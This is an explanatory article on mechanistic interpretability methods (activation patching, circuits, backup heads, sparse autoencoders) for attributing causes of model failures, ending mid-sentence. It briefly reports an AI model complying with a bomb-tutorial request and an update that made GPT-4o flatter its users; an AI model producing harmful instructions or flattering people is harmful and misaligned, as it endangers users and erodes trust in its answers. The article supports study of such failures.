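# Distributed causes and unexplained computation in accounts of why AI models fail

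## What it means to find the cause of a model failure

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and sometimes the text is harmful. Mechanistic interpretability is AI research that tries to explain a model's outputs by examining its internal computation. These explanations are usually partial. Researchers may find many parts that each contributed a little to the harmful answer, or they may find one part that explains some of the effect and be unable to explain the rest. Whether an investigator may then name a single mechanism as the cause depends on how much of the computation the explanation covers and on what the investigator means by a cause.

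Take a user who asks a chat model for a tutorial on making a bomb. The developer trained the model to refuse such requests, but this time it starts writing the tutorial. Which part of the model produced that answer? Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, approach the question by giving each harmful request a harmless twin. The twin of the bomb request asks for a tutorial on making a book. They run the model on both prompts, copy the internal values of one part from the harmless run into the harmful run, and measure how far the output moves. Their measure is the indirect effect of a part M:

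IE(M) = d(H, S) − d(H′, S)

Here H is the set of probabilities that the model assigns to every possible next token after the harmful prompt, S is the corresponding set for the harmless prompt, and H′ is what H becomes after the swap. The distance d between two sets is the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities for each token. If the distance to S is 1.2 before the swap and 0.9 after it, the indirect effect is 0.3. A negative value means the swap moved the output further from the harmless one. The formula covers only one of the hundreds of next-token predictions that make up a tutorial.

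### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, whose thousands of simple units, or neurons, transform the information at one position. Each head and each MLP block adds its output to a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as simply the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers:

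x = e + c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

An activation is the vector of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token. Each c is the vector that one component outputs. According to *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026), researchers can examine each of these output vectors on its own.

Finally, the model multiplies the total by a matrix to give every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. This operation is linear apart from a rescaling step, so the score can also be split into a sum. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) uses this to derive each component's direct contribution to the score. For example, one head might add 0.8 to the score of "Sure", and one MLP block might subtract 0.3.

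Direct contributions account for only the last step of the computation. A late component's output depends non-linearly on what earlier components have added to the residual stream, so an early head with a direct contribution of zero can still decide the answer by changing what a later MLP block does. Researchers therefore also intervene on the model.

Heads, MLP blocks and neurons are components, parts of a model that researchers can test separately. They are often hard to interpret, so much recent work uses features instead. A feature is a direction in activation space that tends to correspond to a recognisable concept, such as a comma inside a list of numbers. To find features, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rebuild each activation using a few features from a large dictionary. The rebuilt activation never exactly matches the original, and the difference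 between them is the reconstruction error. A circuit is a subset of components or features, with the connections between them, that researchers say carries out one behaviour.

### Patching, ablation, sufficiency and necessity

The swap in the bomb example is an example of activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the technique with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt and overwrites one activation with the saved one. If the score for "Paris" rises and the score for "Rome" falls, the overwritten activation had something to do with the landmark. The researcher then repeats the procedure for every layer or head of interest.

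Ablation, which sets a component's contribution to zero or to its average over many texts, is cruder than patching. A component may matter because it handles English, or grammar, or locations in general, and ablation disturbs all of these together, whereas patching between two near-identical prompts disturbs only what differs between them. Ablation can also put the model into a state that it never reaches on real text. *reward-lens* (2026), which documents a software library for studying reward models (the models that score answers during training), gives this warning about zero ablation. Using the average can cause the same problem. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) repeats Nanda's example of two neurons whose joint activations always lie on a circle. Their average is the centre of the circle, a value that the pair never takes.

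The direction of a patch also affects what it tests. The prompt that elicits the behaviour is called clean, and the other is called corrupted. Putting a part's corrupted value into a clean run tests whether the part is necessary for the behaviour, while putting its clean value into a corrupted run tests whether the part is sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda use an imaginary circuit to show how far the results of the two tests can differ. In this circuit, parts A and B feed part C, and only C feeds the output.

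| How C works | Corrupting one part of a clean run | Restoring one part of a corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | A, B and C each break the behaviour | Only C restores it |
| C needs either A or B | Only C breaks it | A, B and C each restore it |

A researcher who ran only one test could miss two of the three parts. Ganguli and Moraffah's swap puts harmless values into the harmful run, so it is a test of necessity if the harmful answer is the behaviour to explain.

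Evidence that a component is sufficient to change a model's output can mislead researchers about how the model originally produced that output. When a researcher restores a late component to its value from the clean run, that value already reflects everything earlier components did, so the patch can succeed even if the important work took place upstream. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a subtler problem with patches along a single direction in activation space. Such a direction can combine two unrelated ones: one that differs between the prompts but affects nothing later, and one that can change the output but that the model does not normally use. The patch then changes the answer through a route that played no part in the original computation.

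### Spread causes and undescribed computation

Suppose that careful patching yields no single decisive part. There are two quite different reasons why that might happen, and people often confuse them.

The cause of a model's behavior can be spread across many components. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) found this in how Pythia-2.8b, an open research model, recalls facts. On a prompt such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", some attention heads promote facts about the Colosseum (Italy, Rome) regardless of what the prompt asks for. Other heads promote countries in general (Italy, Spain) regardless of the landmark. A group of mixed heads does both, and the MLP blocks promote many countries at once. The model answers "Italy" because all four contributions overlap on it, although most of the individual mechanisms could not do the task alone. The researchers can name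 and describe these parts, but no single part explains the answer.

The other reason is that part of the computation remains undescribed, and that part may contain a decisive mechanism. Mueller gives an example from Pythia-70M, a much smaller model. Marks and colleagues had traced how it continues a numbered list with "4", and their circuit included a feature for "the next item in a sequence" that had no inputs. The inputs were missing because the method kept only features with a measurable effect on the final output. When Mueller reran the method with that feature as the target, it revealed an orderly and fairly compact chain that ran from features for particular numbers, through features for lists of numbers, to features for increasing sequences.

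An invented example shows why the distinction matters for a harmful answer. Suppose a model will begin with either "Sure" or "Sorry", and "Sure" leads by 6 logits. In one such model, twenty known components each add 0.5 to the lead, and everything else, also known, subtracts 4. The explanation is complete, but the cause is spread across the twenty components. Removing any one of them leaves a lead of 5.5, and it takes thirteen removals to produce a refusal, assuming the rest of the model does not react. Backup components can break that assumption by compensating for the ones removed.

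In another model, researchers have found three components that each add 1 to the lead, and have not described the rest of the computation. Within the rest, one neuron adds 7 and many small effects subtract 4. The three components account for half of the total lead of 6, and each is minor, yet removing the undescribed neuron would produce a refusal. An investigator who concluded from those three components that the failure had many small causes would be wrong. Patching the whole undescribed remainder at once would show that it matters, but not whether it contains one mechanism or a thousand.

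The coverage fraction (the share of a behaviour that an explanation accounts for) is no evidence of whether the cause is single or distributed.

### But-for causes, contributing factors and overdetermination

Lawyers and accident investigators have had to decide what counts as a cause for much longer than AI researchers have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, the standard legal test is whether the harm would have occurred but for the defendant's action. For example, if someone unplugs a freezer and the food spoils, unplugging it is a but-for cause because the food would have kept if the freezer had stayed plugged in.

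In court, the but-for test often fails for lack of proof. If a defendant destroyed a tugboat's life preserver and a sailor later drowned, nobody can establish whether a shipmate would have thrown it in time. This is much less of a problem with a language model, because researchers can rerun it with one part changed. But the test also doesn't specify what should replace the removed part, a difficulty from the legal literature that applies equally to models. Replacing a component's value with zero, an average, or a value from another prompt creates three different counterfactuals, and the component may be a but-for cause in one but not another. The test also counts too many things as causes. Oxygen in the air was necessary for England's defeat of the Spanish Armada, and the components that process English are necessary for almost any English answer. A well-matched pair of prompts keeps such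 background conditions fixed.

Accident investigators use a looser standard. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Investigation report terminology* defines a factor as contributing if, without it, the accident would probably not have happened, the accident would probably have been less serious, or another contributing factor would probably not have existed. On the bureau's scale, "probable" means 66% or more. For example, a driver who brakes too late on worn tyres and hits the car in front might still have hit it with good tyres, but more slowly. In that case, the worn tyres contributed to the damage even though they were not a but-for cause of the collision.

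The but-for test fails in cases of overdetermination. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, both rocks hit it at the same moment, and either would have shattered it. Without Suzy's rock the bottle still breaks, and the same is true of Billy's. The test therefore implies that neither rock was a cause, a conclusion that courts reject in the equivalent case of two fires that join and burn down a house. One repair philosophers have proposed, which Andreas and Guenther (2022) describe, is to test for dependence while the other cause is switched off. In a model, this means ablating components in combination, and the number of combinations grows quickly. A thousand components make 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million triples.

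It is uncertain how often models contain overdetermined causes. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated the simultaneous kind in a large language model, and that parallel causes in networks usually add up, so each has a measurable effect. Additive causes can still defeat the but-for test. In the invented model with twenty equal components, any nine would have been enough to beat the 4 logits on the other side, so no single component was necessary or sufficient. The law imposes liability for each factor in a smaller version of this case, where any two of three factors would have been enough. If the opposing push in the model rises from 4 to 9.8 logits, the lead shrinks to 0.2, and removing any one component produces a refusal. All twenty are then but-for causes, although their contributions haven't changed. A finding that component seven caused the harmful answer would then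 be true but badly misleading.

### One output, a tendency, and training

Someone who asks "Why did the model do that?" may be asking about the answer one user received, the model's tendency to give such answers, or the training that produced that tendency.

Explaining even a single answer usually involves chance, because a model normally picks each token at random according to the probabilities it has computed. If a patch lowers the probability of "Sure" from 60% to 20%, it doesn't follow that the user would have received a refusal. Courts have met the same problem, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a modified test of whether an act was necessary for the harm to have been as likely as it was.

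Most patching studies report averages over many prompts, which describe a component's general tendency. A component that raises the rate of harmful answers from 2% to 5% across a thousand requests may have had no effect on the request under investigation. The ATSB has a separate category, "other factor that increased risk", for factors that probably did not contribute on the occasion in question and for those where the evidence does not settle the matter. Averages also depend on the prompts tested, and Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching results do not extend to behaviour outside that set.

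Patching a finished model can locate a mechanism, but it cannot identify the training documents or reward signal that created it. To find those, researchers have to compare versions of the model or retrain it without the data they suspect. Even then, they cannot assume that whatever created the mechanism also caused the model's answer. Mueller recalls Ned Hall's story of a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks and survives. The boulder made him duck, and ducking saved him, but the boulder did not cause his survival. Similarly, a training change may create a feature that produces an answer the model would have given without the change.

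Between them, published investigations address all three questions. The best-known circuit in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, explains a tendency across many sentences of one form, whereas Anthropic's attribution graphs trace the influences behind one output on one prompt. Work on refusal mostly concerns tendencies. Studies of models that misbehave after fine-tuning examine both a tendency and the training behind it, and OpenAI's explanation of why an update had made GPT-4o flatter its users focused mainly on training. The investigators of the TWA Flight 800 crash had a single event to explain.

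## A sentence-completion circuit in GPT-2 and its backup components

GPT-2 small is a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain how it handles one task, which they called indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The model is tiny by current standards and the task is easy, but researchers have returned to the circuit for this task so often that they know the circuit's gaps unusually well.

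Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects. They measured the model's performance by its logit difference, the score of the right name minus the score of the wrong one. Across 100,000 sentences the difference averaged 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The model scored the right name higher in 99.3% of the sentences.

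### Seven classes of attention heads

The circuit in GPT-2 solves the task roughly as a person could, by listing the names, crossing out the one that occurs twice and writing down the one that is left. Wang and colleagues found it with a technique they named path patching. They replaced one head's output with its output from a sentence with three unrelated names, and let the change act only along a chosen route by freezing the other heads along the way at their original values. They looked first for heads that changed the final scores directly, then for heads that changed those heads, and so on back towards the input. They found 26 heads, which they grouped into seven classes.

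| Class | Heads | Role in the Mary and John sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Register, at the second "John", that the name has occurred before |
| Induction | 4 | Register the same repetition by a different route, using the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Carry this information to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers away from "John" |
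| Name mover | 3 | Attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its score |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Do little normally, but raise the score of "Mary" if the name movers are missing |

The S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) carry two signals. One is the position of the first "John", and the other is the name itself. By patching in outputs from altered sentences, Wang and colleagues changed each signal separately, and they found that a simple sum predicts the logit difference with an average error of 7%:

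logit difference ≈ 2.31 P + 0.99 T

P is 1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it is reversed. T is 1 if the name signal is correct, 0 if it refers to an unrelated name and −1 if it is reversed. Reversing only the position signal lowered the measured logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so the wrong name had the higher logit on average. Reversing only the name signal lowered the difference to 1.77. By a but-for test, the position signal is therefore a cause of the correct answer on average, but the name signal is not, even though it clearly contributes.

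### What the 87% measures

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit for faithfulness by replacing the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over sentences that followed the same template but used three unrelated names. These averages still indicate that a name belongs at a certain point, but not which name occurs twice. With the other heads disabled in this way, the circuit's logit difference was 0.46 lower than the full model's 3.56, so it achieved 87% of the model's performance.

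That 87% is a ratio of two averages, so it doesn't mean that the circuit explains 87% of the sentences, or 87% of the computation behind any one of them. The researchers also left all the MLP blocks running. When they disabled every MLP block after the first, the logit difference fell to −1.1, and disabling the first block alone had a similar effect. The 26 heads therefore produce 87% of the preference only when the MLP blocks are running, and nobody had described what those blocks do. They are an unexplained residual, much like the reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder.

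The circuit's share of the model also depends on how one counts heads. Its 26 heads are 18% of the model's 144, but Wang and colleagues give the figure as 1.1% because they count each head separately at every token position.

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) points out that faithfulness can exceed 100%, so it is not a true share. Suppose some heads add 8 to the logit difference and others subtract 4. A circuit of only the helpful heads would have a logit difference of 8, twice that of the whole model. Something similar may have happened with a simpler 13-head circuit that Wang and colleagues built for comparison. It omitted all the negative and backup name movers, yet its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, while the full circuit's was off by 0.46. A researcher who relied on faithfulness alone would have chosen the smaller circuit and never learned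 about the backups.

The completeness test is meant to catch such omissions. The researcher removes the same set of heads K from the circuit C and from the whole model M, and compares their average logit differences, F:

incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

If C contains everything the model uses for the task, the circuit and the full model should perform similarly when the same set of heads, K, is removed from both, whatever K is. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million possible subsets, so Wang and colleagues tried only a sample. The difference in performance was small when they removed random sets or one whole class at a time. When they instead built up K one head at a time to make the difference as large as possible, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the full model's score of 3.56. By coincidence, the circuit also scores 87% of 3.56 when everything else is disabled. That is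 a good result for the circuit, but a difference of 3.09 means that it can be a very poor guide to how the model behaves once some heads are missing. The worst sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not interpret them.

The third test, minimality, checks whether the circuit contains unnecessary heads. For each head, the researchers looked for a set of other heads whose removal would make that head matter. Every head passed, but the standard was low. Two of the backup heads passed despite changing the logit difference by only 0.04, about 1% of the original.

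Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model finds the answer by detecting which name is repeated, repeating the correct name as well should cause errors. They inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the part where John gives away the milk, and the model preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors. This is good evidence that detecting repetition matters. However, Wang and colleagues acknowledged that someone could have found these examples without the circuit, and that they did not fully understand what the model was doing on them.

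The circuit was never meant to explain some other failures. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small gets about 80% of IOI prompts right. This is probably lower than the 99.3% reported by Wang and colleagues because they compared only the two names. The model gave the right name an average probability of 49%. An explanation of why the model prefers "Mary" to "John" does not account for an error in which it writes "the" instead of "Mary".

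### Backup heads and self-repair

Wang and colleagues found the backups by accident. To check that they had not missed any name movers, they disabled all three at once, expecting the model to fail. The logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had begun to raise the score of "Mary", and the negative name movers were lowering it less. One of them had even begun to raise it. They labelled the eight strongest new contributors backup name mover heads, though the cut-off at eight was arbitrary. Four of these resemble ordinary name movers, two copy both names equally, and the other two mostly track John.

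Wang and colleagues suspected that the backup components came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so might train it to work without them. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same backup behaviour in a model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation. They suggested, as a conjecture, that training itself may sometimes break parts of a network, and so favour networks that still work when parts fail.

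Their model had 7 billion parameters, and they tested it on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's importance by its direct effect and its total effect. The direct effect is the amount the layer's output adds to the score of the model's top answer. The total effect is the amount that score falls when the researchers replace the layer's output with one from another prompt and let all later layers respond. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it.

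The later layers were compensating. In one example, when the researchers replaced the output of attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads to replace severed ones. Some late MLP blocks, which normally lower the top answer's score, also compensated by lowering it less when the attention layer that promoted the answer was removed. At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. If a layer had contributed 2 logits directly, removing it would lower the answer's score by only about 0.6.

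The Hydra comparison fits only one of these responses, the one in which layer 20 contributes more and so does work that the missing layer did. In the other, the answer has less support and an MLP block suppresses it less, but no component takes over the missing layer's work. The balance between the two responses changed with depth. At layer 23 of 32, where compensation was most predictable, nearly all of it came from the MLP blocks.

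McGrath and colleagues recognized that this makes it unclear whether the responsible component is the layer that acted in the intact model or the layers that would have acted if that layer were removed.

### Preemption and witnesses

In another version of the story of Suzy and Billy, her rock shatters the bottle a moment before his would have. The but-for test again fails to count her throw as a cause, although this time only her rock did the damage. Philosophers call such cases preemption.

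The name movers are in Suzy's position. (To match the backups, Billy would have to wait and throw only if Suzy did not.) A researcher who removes one part at a time will give the name movers a low score, because the backups hide the loss. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, set out to correct for this. They start from two standard measures, which correspond to the tests of necessity and sufficiency by patching:

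NIE(M) = Y(a, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′))

PIE(M) = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′, M(a′))

M is the set of components under test, a is the original prompt, and a′ is an altered prompt in which a third name replaces the second "John". Y(a, M(a′)) is the logit difference when the model runs on the original prompt but M takes its values from the altered one. The natural indirect effect (NIE) is how much the logit difference falls when M alone is corrupted, and the pure indirect effect (PIE) is how much it recovers when the model runs on the altered prompt and M alone is restored.

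Their addition comes from philosophical work on actual causation, the study of what caused a particular event. A witness is a component downstream of M that the researcher holds at its original value, so that it cannot react when M changes. With a set of witnesses W, the first formula becomes:

NIE(M; W) = Y(a, M(a), W(a)) − Y(a, M(a′), W(a))

Suppose the name movers contribute 2 logits and the backups contribute 0.5, but the backups rise to 2.3 when the name movers are missing. Removing the name movers then lowers the total by only 0.2, from 2.5 to 2.3, while removing the backups lowers it by 0.5. If the researcher holds the backups at 0.5, removing the name movers lowers the total by the full 2.

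The measurements on GPT-2 show the same reversal. Scored alone, the backups had an NIE of 0.74 and the name movers only 0.14. With witnesses, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. Researchers seldom know in advance which components will compensate, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues average over many random choices of witnesses. Simply holding everything else fixed would also be misleading, because the S-inhibition heads work by redirecting the name movers and would seem to do almost nothing if the name movers were fixed too.

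Pinning is more useful for finding out what happened in an incident than for preventing it from happening again. Suppose a model with internals arranged like this circuit gives a user a harmful answer. Pinning helps identify the components that produced the answer in that run, but it doesn't show that disabling them would have prevented it. The backups are free to respond in the real model, so the user would probably have received the same text. The lower score of 0.14 is therefore the relevant one for prevention.

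The pinned run is also artificial, because it removes the name movers but holds the backups at the outputs they produce when the name movers are present. This combination never occurs in the unaltered model. Ordinary patching has the same weakness, but an investigator who reports a pinned effect should at least say which components were pinned. The investigator would also have to apply the formula to the prompt in question, because the published scores are averages over many prompts.

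An accurate finding would be that the name movers produced the answer and that the backups would have produced nearly the same answer without them. That is two statements, and a single-cause finding has room for only one. (Some theories of causation avoid the choice by assigning degrees of responsibility.)

### Necessity and specificity in larger models

Averaging over every possible set of components is impossible in a large model, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues built a search method, JuntaLearner. It gives each attention head a trainable score that determines how often that head is selected. At each step it draws several sets of heads, corrupts each set, and raises the scores of heads in the sets whose corruption did the most damage. The sets shrink as the search proceeds. On Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, they go from 142 heads to 7. Large sets can reveal heads that matter only in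 combination, and smaller sets help separate the important heads from those that were merely drawn with them.

The researchers judge the resulting circuits by faithfulness and by two further measures. "Kill" measures necessity. It is the damage done by corrupting the circuit, divided by the damage done by corrupting all the heads:

kill = (intact − circuit corrupted) / (intact − all heads corrupted)

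Each term is an average logit difference, and nothing is held fixed, so backup components can respond to the removal. "Net" measures specificity. It is the kill score, capped at 1, minus the average damage the same removal does to the model's other tasks. If removing a circuit does 90% of the possible damage to IOI and an average of 10% to other tasks, its net score is 0.8. Without this correction, heads used in many unrelated tasks would look like excellent explanations of each task.

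Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B on five tasks: IOI, subject–verb agreement, two-digit addition, continuing a repeated sequence, and tracking which object is in which box. The last two models are larger than GPT-2, but all three are small by 2026 standards. The table gives mean scores over the fifteen combinations of model and task, weighted to favour small circuits.

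| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, best settings for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Removing one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |

With one setting per model, JuntaLearner does barely better than removing heads one at a time. The top row looks stronger, but the researchers chose its settings using the same scores reported in the table, which favours that row. JuntaLearner's clearest advantage is on Llama, where its average across the tasks beat the other methods on all three measures. It also took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for testing every head separately.

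Witnesses mattered less than the GPT-2 example suggests. Pinning all eligible witnesses during the search lowered all three scores on GPT-2 and Llama. On Qwen3 it raised the net score but lowered kill and faithfulness. The researchers' standard setting for each model pins no witnesses. Testing heads in sets helped consistently, and it can expose a backup by removing it together with the head it backs up. These results don't refute the argument for witnesses. A circuit scores well on kill if removing it does damage while backups are free to respond, and finding such circuits is a different goal from finding what acted in the intact model.

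The comparison with Matryoshka Attribution shows that the components that can sustain a behaviour are often not the ones whose removal stops it. Arora and colleagues train their method to preserve the original behaviour while keeping a randomly chosen number of top-ranked components and corrupting the rest. It therefore ranks components by how well they sustain the behaviour, which is close to a test of sufficiency. When they wrote, it led the public leaderboard of a benchmark for locating circuits, with a score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute much of its lead over their own method on that benchmark's main score to circuits that outperform the intact model. On their fifteen combinations, Matryoshka Attribution beat JuntaLearner's standard setting on faithfulness in eight, but lost on kill in twelve and on net in thirteen.

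### AND, OR and ADDER arrangements

Chen and colleagues (2025) describe how components can combine as AND, OR and ADDER gates. Vaidyanathan and colleagues cite this work as an alternative to searching over sets, one in which the researcher specifies the possible interactions in advance. A toy model shows how each arrangement affects the usual tests. It has two parts, A and B, and outputs 2 when both work.

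| Arrangement | Output lost when A alone is removed | Output regained when A alone is restored |
|---|---|---|
| AND: needs both A and B | 2 | 0 |
| OR: needs either A or B | 0 | 2 |
| ADDER: A and B each add 1 | 1 | 1 |

The AND and OR rows follow the same pattern as Heimersheim and Nanda's imaginary circuit. Restoring one part at a time misses an AND pair, and removing one part at a time misses an OR pair. Both tests find the parts of an ADDER, though in a real model each part's effect may be too small to pass a researcher's cut-off.

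The scores can also add up to the wrong total. In the AND arrangement, removing either A or B alone lowers the output by 2, so the effects sum to 4 when the output is only 2, an apparent coverage fraction of 200%. In the OR arrangement the sum is zero, even though A and B together produce the entire output. The separate effects sum to the whole only in an ADDER, which is also the only arrangement where it makes sense to say that a component caused a certain percentage of the output.

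The name movers and their backups work somewhat like an OR arrangement, except that the backups contribute fully only when the name movers are absent. Faithfulness is a particularly poor test for missing components in such arrangements. In the toy OR model, a circuit containing only A or only B has a perfect faithfulness score.

### Different circuits that pass the same tests

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses a small example to examine how to choose between two such circuits. An input X is either 0 or 1, A and B each copy it, and the output Y is 1 if either copy is 1. The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all reproduce Y perfectly when the researcher sets everything outside the circuit to 0. A preference for the smallest circuit eliminates {A, B}, the only one that describes the whole model, and leaves {A} and {B} tied. No simplicity rule can break the tie fairly, because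 A and B are interchangeable.

A different experiment, setting A to 1 while X is 0, shows that the circuit {B} is wrong, because the real model outputs 1 and {B} predicts 0. The same experiment on B rules out {A}. Wang and colleagues had used a similar example to argue for their completeness test, which would also find the missing component. Such experiments are easy with two components, but in a real model, a researcher may not know which interventions will separate two parallel routes, especially if one of them is active only in some contexts.

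*The Dead Salmons* describes work by Méloux and colleagues (2025), who searched exhaustively through toy networks and found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour. Many remained after they kept only circuits that were both faithful and minimal. They also found that minor experimental choices can change which circuit a researcher finds. Some of the explanations they found were for networks with random weights, which had learned nothing.

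The paper's title refers to a similar problem in neuroscience. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found voxels, small volumes of the brain image, that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis had tested many voxels without correcting for chance matches.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports a comparable experiment on BERT, an older language model from Google. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing. The researchers then repeated this on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. No layer of the trained model was statistically distinguishable from the random copies, although the later layers showed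 an upward trend. A successful probe was therefore weak evidence that BERT had learned to represent sentiment.

The IOI circuit has better support than that. Wang and colleagues intervened on the model instead of only reading its activations. They also found that the name movers' outputs favoured the name they were reading more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This comparison supports the description of the name movers, but it does not show that the circuit as a whole is the only one that fits.

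The remedy proposed in *The Dead Salmons* is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers should state which questions about the model their explanation must answer, what forms of explanation they considered, and how they measured error. They should then run the same method on randomised versions of the model. If they use B randomised models, and k of them score at least as well as the real one, the p-value is:

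p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

With 20 randomised models, none of which matches the real one, p is 1/21, or just under 0.05. The paper calls this a low bar. The test can expose an explanation that would fit almost any network, but it cannot distinguish between two circuits that both fit the trained one. For such cases, the paper proposes reporting every explanation still consistent with the evidence and running more targeted interventions to rule some out.

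One objection to the proposal is that better interpretability methods will make it unnecessary. Another is that a network implements one particular algorithm and researchers should keep looking for it. The paper's reply to the second objection is persuasive: even if there is one true algorithm, researchers need evidence that singles it out. The paper acknowledges a weakness in its proposal, which is that researchers can still choose questions and candidate explanations that favour the answer they prefer, as long as they disclose the choice. An investigator who found that one of three possible mechanisms fits best would have to report that they considered only three.

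## What sparse autoencoders leave unexplained in Gemma 2

The parts of the GPT-2 circuit were attention heads, and anyone can list all 144 heads in that model. Researchers have no such list of a model's features and have to find them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). If the SAE misses a feature, an investigator cannot name it as the cause of a harmful answer.

Much of the detailed work on what SAEs miss concerns Gemma 2, a family of open language models. Google released it in 2024 along with Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 SAEs for these models. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that training the collection took over 20% as much computation as training GPT-3. Yet at one well-studied layer, these SAEs leave between a fifth and a third of the variation in the activations unexplained, a remainder researchers call dark matter.

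### How an SAE rebuilds an activation

An SAE has two halves. The encoder converts an activation x into a long list of feature strengths f, nearly all of them zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results to produce x̂, the rebuilt activation:

f = σ(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The columns of the matrix W_dec are the feature directions. The SAE learns both matrices and the two vectors of constants, b_enc and b_dec, and the function σ sets weak features to zero. Training minimises

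L = ‖x − x̂‖² + S(f)

The first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error, x − x̂. The second is a penalty for using many features, which in Gemma Scope is the number of active features multiplied by a constant. Other SAEs have no penalty and keep only the k strongest features. Either way, the SAE gives up some accuracy to describe each activation with few features.

Suppose an activation contains 5 units of a "plural noun" direction and, at right angles to it, 1 unit of a direction for Lambeth, a London borough. An SAE with a feature for plural nouns but none for Lambeth might reconstruct 4.8 units of "plural noun" and nothing else. The reconstruction error is then 0.2 units of "plural noun", because the SAE slightly underestimates the strength of a concept it has, plus 1 unit of "Lambeth", because it lacks that concept.

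The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) compares the size of the errors with how much the activations vary in the first place:

FVU = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

Here x̄ is the average activation, and E is the average over many tokens. An SAE that always produced x̄ would score 1, and a perfect one would score 0. If the average squared distance of activations from x̄ is 50 and the average squared error is 10, the FVU is 10/50, or 0.2.

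### A floor that larger dictionaries do not remove

The obvious remedy is a larger dictionary. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, tried this at OpenAI with SAEs of many sizes on GPT-4. The error fell along a smooth curve, but the curve fitted much better once they added a constant that no amount of scaling would remove. One of their fits is

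error = 0.09 + 0.056 C^(−0.084)

The error is a ratio of the same kind as FVU, and C is the computation used for the SAE as a fraction of the computation used to train GPT-4. At C = 0.00001, the formula gives an error of about 0.24, of which 0.09 is the floor.

The researchers had been unsure whether the error should have a floor. They suggested that activations may contain some unstructured noise, which a dictionary of features can hardly compress. In the control experiment behind this idea, described by Shi and colleagues, the error on pure random noise scaled with dictionary size to the power of −0.04, compared with −0.26 on activations from GPT-2 small. Ignoring any floor, doubling the dictionary would cut the error by about 3% on noise and 16% on real activations.

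The floor also depends on the SAE's settings. A second fit by Gao and colleagues, which covers both dictionary size and the number of active features, implies a floor of about 0.20 with 32 active features per token and 0.16 with 512. The floor is therefore a property of a method at a particular setting, and a different method might have a lower one on the same model.

To measure how much the missing part matters to GPT-4, they replaced its activations at one layer with the reconstructions from their largest SAE, which had 16 million features. GPT-4's loss, the standard measure of its error in predicting text, rose to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computation.

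The usual way of scoring the same experiment gives a very different impression:

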